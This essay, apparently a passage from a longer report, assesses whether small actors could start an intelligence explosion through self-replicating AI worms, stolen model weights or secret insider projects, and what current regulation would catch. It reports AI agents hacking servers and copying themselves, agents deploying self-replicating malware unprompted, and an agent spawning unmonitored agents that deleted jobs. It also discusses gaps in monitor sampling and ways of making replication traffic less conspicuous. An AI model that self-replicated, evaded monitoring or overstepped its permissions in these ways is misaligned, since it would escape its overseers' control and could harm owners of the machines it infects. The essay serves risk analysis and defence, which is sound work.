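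The 20% figure is much too high for the television boxes. They have far less memory than Pluralis required, so a large model would have to be split among a huge number of them, and they would spend nearly all their time waiting for messages.

It is optimistic for gaming cards too, because the Pluralis run had only about 60 outside machines at a time. A million cards would also waste some of their work, as DiLoCo's workers do. If each copy of the model took 100 cards, a million cards would hold 10,000 copies that had to be kept in sync. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, training with that many copies would take six times as much computing to match a data centre's results, which would turn eight weeks into almost a year.

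Keeping control of a million gaming computers for that long would be difficult. Neither Kimwolf nor Badbox 2.0 is made up of gaming computers, and people notice when their games slow down and their fans run all night. Google, Human Security and others have also disrupted part of Badbox 2.0, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had earlier cut off 30,000 infected devices. Flooding websites with traffic suits a botnet much better, because each device can do its part alone and an attack can be over quickly. Over three days in November 2025, researchers saw Kimwolf's operators issue 1.7 billion attack commands.

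## Tests of AI programs that copy themselves

Criminals spread botnets such as Kimwolf with ordinary malware, which follows a prewritten script. An AI program might gather machines without a person's help by breaking into a computer, setting up a working copy of itself there and leaving the copy to do the same. In three studies from 2026, AI programs did large parts of this on machines the researchers controlled.

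### The first tests

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-copying into steps. An AI would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of a model's weights, set up a copy on another machine, and keep that copy running for a long time. RepliBench covers these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. None of the first five models AISI tested posed a credible threat, though they could already do many of the steps.

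In a later round of tests, AISI found that the seven models covered were good at obtaining computing power, for example by dealing with cloud companies' systems, but struggled to set up copies and to keep their access to the machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI tested each part of the process separately and doesn't claim that a model able to do every part could put them together.

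In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues, but it had direct access to the destination and didn't have to break in. METR's stricter standard for autonomous replication also requires the AI to earn money and buy computing power. An earlier Fudan study of two models fell short of that standard, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*.

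### Copying onto hacked servers

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested breaking in and copying together. They gave an agent a single instruction to take over a second machine and set up a working AI there. The second machine ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easy weakness. Without help, the agent had to find the weakness, take control of the machine, copy a model's weights and software across, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

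| Model | Took control of the machine | Left a working copy | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% | 27% |

GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 33% of runs, or 15% counting refusals. The headline figures leave out refusals, which is reasonable for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and can't reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% figure therefore measures how often a strong model installed a weaker one.

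Claude Opus 4 already took control of every machine in May 2025. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from better performance on the later steps, moving about 119 gigabytes of files and getting the model running. These steps are ordinary system administration, which companies want their models to be good at, so a developer could hardly hold back this part of the skill without making its product worse.

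Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one A100 chip, also copied itself along a chain of machines, from Canada to the United States, then to Finland, then to India. Each copy attacked the next machine, which had a different weakness, and passed on the original instruction. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human intervention. However, the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent knew where to find the next one. In a separate set of chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. The targets differed from step to step, so the falling success rates don't show that the copies were getting worse.

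A population of such programs grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. With a 33% success rate, a copy would need about three attempts to make another, which would take three hours if each attempt took an hour and easy targets were always available. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade has built a public simulator of this spread, but it assumes that agents would succeed as often in the real world as they did in the test. Each target also needs a powerful graphics chip, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips. They didn't test whether an agent could find such servers.

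### A worm that plans its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team based mostly in Toronto, described a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A conventional worm carries a fixed list of ways into a computer, and defenders can stop it by closing them. Their worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 to examine each machine and plan an attack to suit it. The model needs a single A100 GPU. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their model queries to copies on machines with better chips.

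The team released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's, and left it alone for a week each time. On average it installed itself on 20.4 machines, and the longest chains of copies were seven generations deep. Across all the runs, only 306 of 954 attempts (32%) produced a new copy, but other copies kept returning to the difficult machines until one got in. The worm also exploited some weaknesses that became public only after its model was trained. When the researchers' system supplied published information about them, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

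Much of this success came from the programmers. The model made too many mistakes when it tried to install copies unaided, so the team gave it ready-made tools. With these, it installed copies on 88% of the machines it controlled. The software also broke each attack into stages and stopped the model from repeating failed ideas. A small actor would have to do similar engineering, and Guan and colleagues withheld the details.

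In the main runs, the worm ran its model on a shared pool of chips, whether or not it had captured any. In a separate test, it managed to set up its model on real captured chips in 69% of 32 attempts. The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could connect to every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of the machines.

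### Television boxes and a simulated network

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman on whether a self-copying AI program could persist on cheap household devices. Some of the alarm about the study came from people treating two separate experiments as one.

In the first experiment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Zhou and Freeman ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so they had to split the model among the boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. Nothing copied itself in this experiment. The experiment showed that about $825 worth of very weak hardware can run a moderately capable model, but extremely slowly.

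The second experiment tested whether a model could spread through eight simulated Android devices on a private network in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But Anthropic had removed the login check from a connection that developers use to debug such devices, so the model didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

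The model that could spread was therefore far too big for the boxes, and the smaller ones that might fit were unreliable at it. Saxton had the same problem at home with a cheap computer that had 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 1 billion parameters ran well on it and followed simple rules, but also issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. A version with 4 billion parameters wouldn't fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work.

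Qwen3.6-27B also has fewer than 30 billion parameters, but it completed the whole sequence in Palisade's test in May. Hardware probably explains the difference from Anthropic's result for small models. Palisade's machines had data-centre chips and a common operating system, for which standard AI software exists. A television box has little memory and requires much more improvisation. Small models can do some of this improvisation, and one with 9 billion parameters set up AI software on eight of the nine kinds of hardware that Anthropic tried.

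### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman also forecast small models' progress from how fast they have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that rate continued, a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would reach the level shown in the simplified spreading test by the end of 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months*. The projection concerns general ability, which may not carry over to replication, and the test had no login check. It is therefore not a prediction about the real internet, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* could suggest that it is, because it reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then.

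By early December there appeared to be no public report of a small model passing the test, or of an AI replicator spreading in the wild. The most relevant news, from November, is that Google found an attack program that turned newly published software fixes into working attacks without human involvement (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). This makes the part of the forecast about breaking in more believable. But the program ran on its operator's server, and Google didn't report that it copied itself.

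In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone much further, suggesting that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The October experiments come nowhere near supporting that claim.

### What the sceptics say

Geo News (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, objected that the capable model ran on separate servers and that the simulated devices were deliberately open. The criticism is accurate, and is quoted in *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an article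 on the conservative American site Townhall.

Experts raised similar objections to Palisade's study. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared its test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a company with even moderate monitoring to fare much better, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that other experts doubted a program could move hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network unnoticed.

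The planted weaknesses are a limitation, but they are plausible. Guan and colleagues chose theirs from standard catalogues, including an official American list of flaws that attackers already use. Some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the debugging connection open, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Anthropic's missing login check was therefore realistic for the worst devices on the market.

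Self-copying programs can also avoid moving so much data between victims. Some of Palisade's agents, without prompting, downloaded the public weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. The Toronto worm put its model on only a few machines, and the other machines sent queries to those. Both methods still produce traffic that defenders can look for, but a download from a popular site is less conspicuous than a huge transfer between two office computers.

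Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Palisade's data don't support a claim that strong, because the study didn't test whether the AI could find targets or survive against defenders. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was more cautious about Anthropic's scenario, telling reporters that its likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". At present, these programs probably wouldn't get far in a well-defended network. But installing a model went from rare to routine in nine months, so it would be unwise to rely on AI being bad at the remaining steps.

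### From spreading to self-improvement

A replicator could help start an intelligence explosion if it used its machines for AI research. At 0.39 tokens a second, Anthropic's 15 boxes would take 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token answer and a month to write a million tokens.

Research agents use far more tokens than the television boxes can produce. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August. Criminals sell stolen access to models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Even at $25, $600 would buy 24 million tokens, about 700 times the daily output of the boxes. The comparison is rough, because the $600 also pays for text that the agents read, but a more exact one would be very unlikely to close the gap.

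More television boxes would help, but less than one might expect. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million boxes, could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, which together would produce about as much output as 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s at $2.50 an hour each would cost $2,400 a day. A person who wanted to start an intelligence explosion would do better to rent the chips than to hijack the boxes.

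To improve itself, the replicator would also need to do several things that none of the three studies tested:

1. It would need thinking time to spare. At the speed of the boxes, preparing a new set of devices to run the Gemma model takes 71 to 150 hours, so any research would slow the spread.
2. It would need much better hardware than television boxes for its experiments.
3. It would have to tell real improvements from luck, which much stronger models than Gemma still find difficult.
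4. It would have to build a new model good enough to replace itself, which even the agents in *Athanor* didn't do.
5. It would have to send the new version to its other copies and get them to switch.
6. Each version would have to be enough of an improvement as a researcher to make the next round faster.

Small improvements can happen without any of this. Guan and colleagues didn't tell their worm to improve itself, but it sometimes rewrote its own code to get past an obstacle. In Anthropic's study, the 9-billion-parameter model left notes for the next generation about what had gone wrong. Its success rate at setting up AI software rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. Later copies thus did better without any training, but only at installing software. Their success rate can't go above 100%, and even a perfect rate wouldn't bring them closer to designing a better model.

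Self-copying programs might also evolve. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects many to look for changes that would help them operate better and then make copies with those changes. The surviving changes would be those that helped a program spread and avoid removal. AI research would use scarce computing power for a benefit that might never arrive, so copies that did it would tend to lose out to the others.

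A replicator could upgrade itself with far fewer resources by downloading the next open-weight model that a company publishes. It would then improve as fast as open models do. That would be a serious security problem, but the program would rely on other people's progress without speeding it up.

A replicator that captured data-centre chips would be more worrying. A thousand H100s with fast connections would be more hardware than any of the decentralised training runs has used so far. Palisade's agents can already install a model on an A100, and Anthropic warned that future replicators might target data-centre processors, though its experiments didn't demonstrate this. The owners of such chips have good reason to monitor their use, and would probably notice an intruder sooner than the owner of a television box. The replicator would also need a better model. Qwen3.6-27B can run on one chip,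 but it is much weaker than the best open models, and a stronger one would occupy many more of the captured chips before any research began.

### Replicators that rent their model

METR described the broader danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Such an agent wouldn't have to hijack computers if it could rent chips with money from fraud or legitimate work. The company renting out the chips might not know that its customer was a program.

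*Personality self-replicators* describes an even lighter kind of replicator, which copies only its instructions and stored notes and uses a model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It doesn't have to move large model weights, so it avoids the main weakness of the television boxes. It could revise its own instructions and tools, but like a small group that rents a model, it couldn't retrain the model and could lose its account at any time.

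In 2026, a botnet with leaked login details sent millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the access, according to Help Net Security. An intelligence explosion would need access for much longer. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using rented models, to show that it could spread without relying on a provider that could cut it off.

Someone might release a replicator on purpose, or one might start without anyone intending it. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also cite a study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a cluster of machines. In August 2026 Anthropic put three Claude agents to work on the same program with conflicting goals and didn't tell them about each other. The agents decided that the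 others were obstructing them and deployed self-replicating malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The report doesn't suggest that the agents were copying themselves, but it does suggest that a model may use self-replicating malware without being asked to.

### Detection and removal

AI replicators leave more traces than ordinary worms. They move very large files, use graphics chips at odd times and scan the network for targets. A model that runs on 15 devices at once also has to send messages between them constantly. Anthropic recommends that internet providers look for such traffic and quarantine infected homes. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, when providers cleaned up the Mirai botnet, quarantine cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% where customers received no notice.

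Those figures allow a rough comparison between spread and removal. At a constant rate, clearing 92% of infections in 14 days halves their number every 3.8 days, and clearing 74% in the same period halves it every 7.2 days. Nairametrics reports that Anthropic expects a replicator to need one or two days for each new host. The estimate of 71 to 150 hours for the larger model is about three to six days. The table shows what would happen if every copy always found another easy target.

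| Time to double without removal | With the slower clean-up | With the faster clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | doubles every 2.8 days | doubles every 4.2 days |
| 3 days | doubles every 5 days | doubles every 2 weeks |
| 6 days | doubles every 5 weeks | shrinks by half every 11 days |

Tom's Hardware points out that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at the fastest set-up speed, but the copies would work at the same time. If nothing went wrong, growing from one copy of the Gemma model to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or 7 to 15 weeks at three to six days per doubling. Removing copies makes a large difference because they spread so slowly.

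Faster clean-up would make even more difference to a model that needs 15 boxes at once. A group of 15 would typically lose one within about six hours, long before the model could set up another group. The model would need spare boxes and a way to bring them in quickly. Manufacturers can also reduce the number of easy targets. Britain has banned the sale of internet-connected devices with default passwords, though millions of older devices will stay in use for years.

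AI programs can copy themselves faster on company networks, because the machines there have better chips. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to install a copy. The median company took 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite. The Toronto worm spread through half its network in about five days without trying to hide. Copies that survive a clean-up can attack the cleaned machines again. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections and making every machine prove its identity each time it connects to another. They also suggest using the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses before a worm finds them.

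## What a malicious actor could steal or misuse

A self-copying program can only use a model that fits on the machines it infects. Someone who stole a leading model could choose the hardware to run it on, and that model would be a far better AI researcher than any a self-copying program has used so far. The table applies the four conditions for starting an intelligence explosion to four kinds of actor.

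| Actor | Capable system | Computing | Closing the loop | Keeping a lead | Lacks institutional backing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Stolen access or an open-weight model | A few chips | No | No | Yes |
| Organised group | The same, or perhaps stolen weights | Dozens of chips, perhaps a thousand | Only with much more autonomous AI | Very unlikely | Yes, unless a state sponsors it |
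| Insiders at a lab | Yes | Their employer's, until someone notices | More likely than for any outsider | Perhaps briefly | Partly |
| State | Probably, by theft or its own work | Yes, in the richest states | About as likely as for a large lab | Possibly | No |

AI is making lone criminals more like organised groups, at least in hacking, but hacking skill doesn't give them a data centre. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals attacking many victims, work that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

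A state has institutional backing even if only a dozen officials know about a theft. Insiders are harder to classify, because a few employees who misuse their company's chips have its resources without its consent. They are a small actor only in the sense that few people decide to start an intelligence explosion.

### What stolen weights give a thief

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough chips to run it without restrictions or monitoring. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts fit together, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

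The thief could also retrain the stolen model, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But the weights don't come with the training data, the company's records of failed experiments, or the staff who know what to try next.

A stolen model also goes out of date. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so stealing a model already on sale would soon give little advantage over downloading an open-weight one. An unreleased model would be worth more. Anthropic has one, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On a broader index, Model 2 was only about a month ahead.

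Ideas are easier to steal than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short conversation or a few lines of code can give away an important method. However, a stolen idea wouldn't help a small group catch up with the lab it came from, because the lab would still have it.

### How many AI workers a thief could run

The number of AI workers a thief could run depends on how much text the chips can produce and how much each worker needs:

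workers = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per worker

Companies don't publish either number for their leading models, but prices give a rough idea of both. RAND estimated that running a leading model in 2024 cost less than $5 per million tokens. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, as Jaffe and Sherburn assume, it would have to produce at least 500,000 tokens an hour, or about 139 a second, to match that cost.

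OpenAI's figures for August give some idea of how many tokens a worker uses. The median researcher's $600 a day would buy about 24 million tokens, spread over 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. That is about 7.7 million tokens per eight-hour day, or 270 a second. This may be too high, since some of the money pays for text that the agents read, so the table also includes an assumed rate of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second.

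| H100s | Rent per day | Total tokens per second | Workers at 270 tokens per second | Workers at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $1,900 | 4,400 | 16 | 90 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | 139,000 | 510 | 2,800 |
| 300,000 | $18 million | 42 million | 150,000 | 830,000 |

These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low, because models, chips and prices have all changed since 2024. They also leave no chips for experiments. If the thief used half the chips to test ideas, there would be half as many workers.

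A few dozen chips may be close to the minimum for running a leading model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 32 of them hold about 2.6 terabytes, and RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights alone take up terabytes. The thief might have room for only one copy, although one copy can serve many workers at once. A small model would allow more workers. Anthropic's estimate for a botnet running Gemma implies about 1,300 tokens a second per H100, enough for about 150 workers on 32 chips, but those workers would be much worse at research.

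Anthropic's most-used internal platform has 30,000 workers, roughly 1,800 times as many as a thief with 16. If the company took a month to double software efficiency, the simple growth equation implies that the thief would take about 150 years. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, and if the thief were as short of chips for experiments as of workers, it would take nearly eight years. A gang that spent $22 million a year on 1,000 chips would still be far behind.

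A thief with 300,000 chips, about as many as the largest data centres have, could instead run several times as many workers as Anthropic's platform did. A theft could therefore let a state with enough chips start an intelligence explosion, but it would do little for a gang.

### How well the labs protect their models

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. It also defines five levels of security, based on which attackers each level should stop.

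| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Only the top security level, SL5, is meant to withstand a determined effort by the strongest states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out what that level would require.

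*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, though this is a commentator's estimate. Anthropic's description of its security suggests that the company falls short of SL3 in one respect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack, and it says no leading developer can.

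The company goes beyond basic precautions by requiring two people to approve access to the weights and by limiting how fast data can leave its network. If the limit were one megabyte a second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, which would give defenders time to notice.

Stronger security may not arrive before AI can do research on its own. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, but its target date for major security improvements is July 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two, but by October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

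An older commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and that it wasn't on track to do so in time. This is partly because strong security makes research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stopping the most capable states from getting insights could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and remote work.

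### What people have stolen so far

By 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites reports of a 2023 leak of a Meta language model and a 2024 leak of a Mistral model said to be close to GPT-4. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology.

In the best-known case of 2026, contractors gained access to a model but not its weights. The contractors, who worked at companies that label data for Anthropic, obtained a key in April that let them use Claude Mythos Preview. They could use the model for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used another organisation's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack more victims.

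The public record probably leaves out some thefts. RAND notes that the most skilled intruders usually stay hidden for years, and experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of major state attacks.

The largest known campaigns were attempts to distil Claude without permission. Anthropic attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

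| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, based on traffic that outsiders can't inspect. If they are right, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one set of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

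A campaign much smaller than Alibaba's could still be useful. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and they clearly improve another model at coding, hacking or biology. Alibaba collected about 15,000 times as many. A small group could probably collect 10,000, though its model would still be less capable than Claude.

Some of the companies also used Claude to develop AI directly. Alibaba used it to research model architecture and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used it to filter training data and write tasks, and SenseTime had it launch and monitor training runs. These are the closest documented cases to an AI improving other AI through unauthorised access, and all of them involved large companies that already had the chips and staff to use the help.

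### A secret project inside a large developer

A few people inside a large AI company could have access to a leading model, thousands of chips and the company's research records. If AI becomes able to do research with little supervision, a secret project by such insiders is probably the most plausible way for a small group to start an intelligence explosion. It is less plausible today because people still choose most research directions and check the results, so too many colleagues would have to know about the project.

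*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a very small team could direct thousands of AI workers. These workers can't meet with journalists after work, and their managers can read everything they write and erase their memories. The post is about company leaders hiding an intelligence explosion from the public, so a large institution would still be behind it. A group hiding from those leaders could use the same kind of workers, but other people would control the chips and the records.

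If the group diverted 1% of a 300,000-chip data centre, it could run about 1,500 AI workers on those 3,000 chips. That is almost a hundred times as many as the thief with 32 chips could run, but only a twentieth of the number on Anthropic's platform. A doubling that took the company a month would take the group 20 months by the simple equation, or about six months with Davidson and Houlden's values, so the group would normally fall behind its employer.

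A company could have a model capable of improving itself and decide that letting it do so was too dangerous. A few employees who disagreed could then start the process themselves. They might not have to overcome the model's refusals, since companies commonly keep versions without safeguards for testing.

Missing chips would be one of the things most likely to expose the project. At $2.50 an hour each, 3,000 H100s are worth $180,000 a day, and other researchers would want them. Training a new leading model would be even harder to hide, because it would use many chips for months.

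Monitoring could also expose the group, though it has had gaps. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged once gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and staff found out only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was an accident but has no record to check. The incident shows that AI agents can work on important hardware without the company's monitoring detecting them, though it doesn't show that anyone could run a research programme in secret for months.

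Anthropic's monitors check only 0.2% of requests in some internal traffic, but that would still be enough to sample a large project. The chance of checking at least one of its requests is 50% after about 350 requests and 86% after 1,000, a total that 1,500 busy workers would pass quickly. But an automated monitor would also have to recognise the request as suspicious, and people review only about 50 cases a week. Unlogged requests are never sampled.

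Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. This should make it much harder for junior staff to run a secret project, but it would help less against the people who control the records. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

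A colleague might also raise the alarm. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public could dismiss a researcher's warning as hype, and a commenter thinks a whistleblower would need proof such as model outputs or internal logs. A warning about a rogue group should be easier to confirm, because the whistleblower only has to persuade a manager who can check what the chips are doing.

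### Why anyone would try

An intelligence explosion would be a bad plan for most people who want to do harm. It might take months, it could fail at many points, and its creator might be unable to control the result. An extortionist also needs victims who can pay and a working economy to spend the money in. Existing models already help criminals get what they want. In one case Anthropic found, a company used 4,700 AI personas on dating apps to deceive at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

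Terrorists may care less about money, but they too have simpler options, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that even an actor with the resources to develop exceptionally deadly biological weapons has a 1% to 10% chance of trying. Mowshowitz thinks this is too low for large states that expect to succeed. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for deliberately starting an intelligence explosion.

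The people most likely to try may not want to cause harm. Someone seeking great power would have a reason to start an intelligence explosion if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could control it. Others might believe that a rival was about to start one and that they themselves would use the result more responsibly. A few might want AI to replace humanity, or want destruction so badly that the risk of losing control wouldn't deter them.

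States and company insiders have the strongest combination of motive and means. A state losing a technological race might accept a risk it would otherwise reject. An employee who thought a pause was a terrible mistake might see a secret project as a duty, and would already work where the chips are.

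## What governance built around large developers would catch and miss

The insiders and thieves with the best chance of starting an intelligence explosion would depend on a large developer, and most AI rules apply to large developers. Legislators have mainly regulated those that use a lot of training compute or earn a lot of money. Compute and revenue are easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. This approach spares universities and small firms the paperwork, but it also leaves out nearly everyone without institutional backing.

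### Rules in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. That much computing would cost about $15 million at the price DeepSeek paid. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, report serious incidents and reduce risks that include loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

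The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, but only if its officials know the model exists. Their evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so a group that used its model only for its own research would have no reason to notify anyone.

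California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the law's duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish its plans for preventing catastrophes and send state officials summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A start-up like Recursive Superintelligence could spend $150 million of the $650 million it has raised on a run of 10^26 FLOP and avoid most of these duties, because investors' money isn't revenue.

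The only federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

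The accord had no dates until December. The six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

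| Rule | A sudden insight | Theft or misuse | A self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the discoverer trains a very large model and offers it in Europe | The owner must protect the model and report serious incidents | The developer must consider loss of control |
| SB 53 | Only above 10^26 FLOP | The owner must explain how it protects unreleased weights | The developer must report a loss of control that injures or kills someone |
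| White House accord | No | Auditors may notice weak controls | Covers the signatories' own models |

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to train anything, so a compute threshold would never apply to them. The rules help by making the model's owner more careful. But a quiet theft might still go unreported in California, where unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If the thief retrained the model and offered it in Europe, the Commission's guidance would treat the thief as a new developer only if the retraining took more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is about $50 million worth of compute.

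A self-copying program also spreads without any training, and the people who own the machines it infects are mostly outside these laws.

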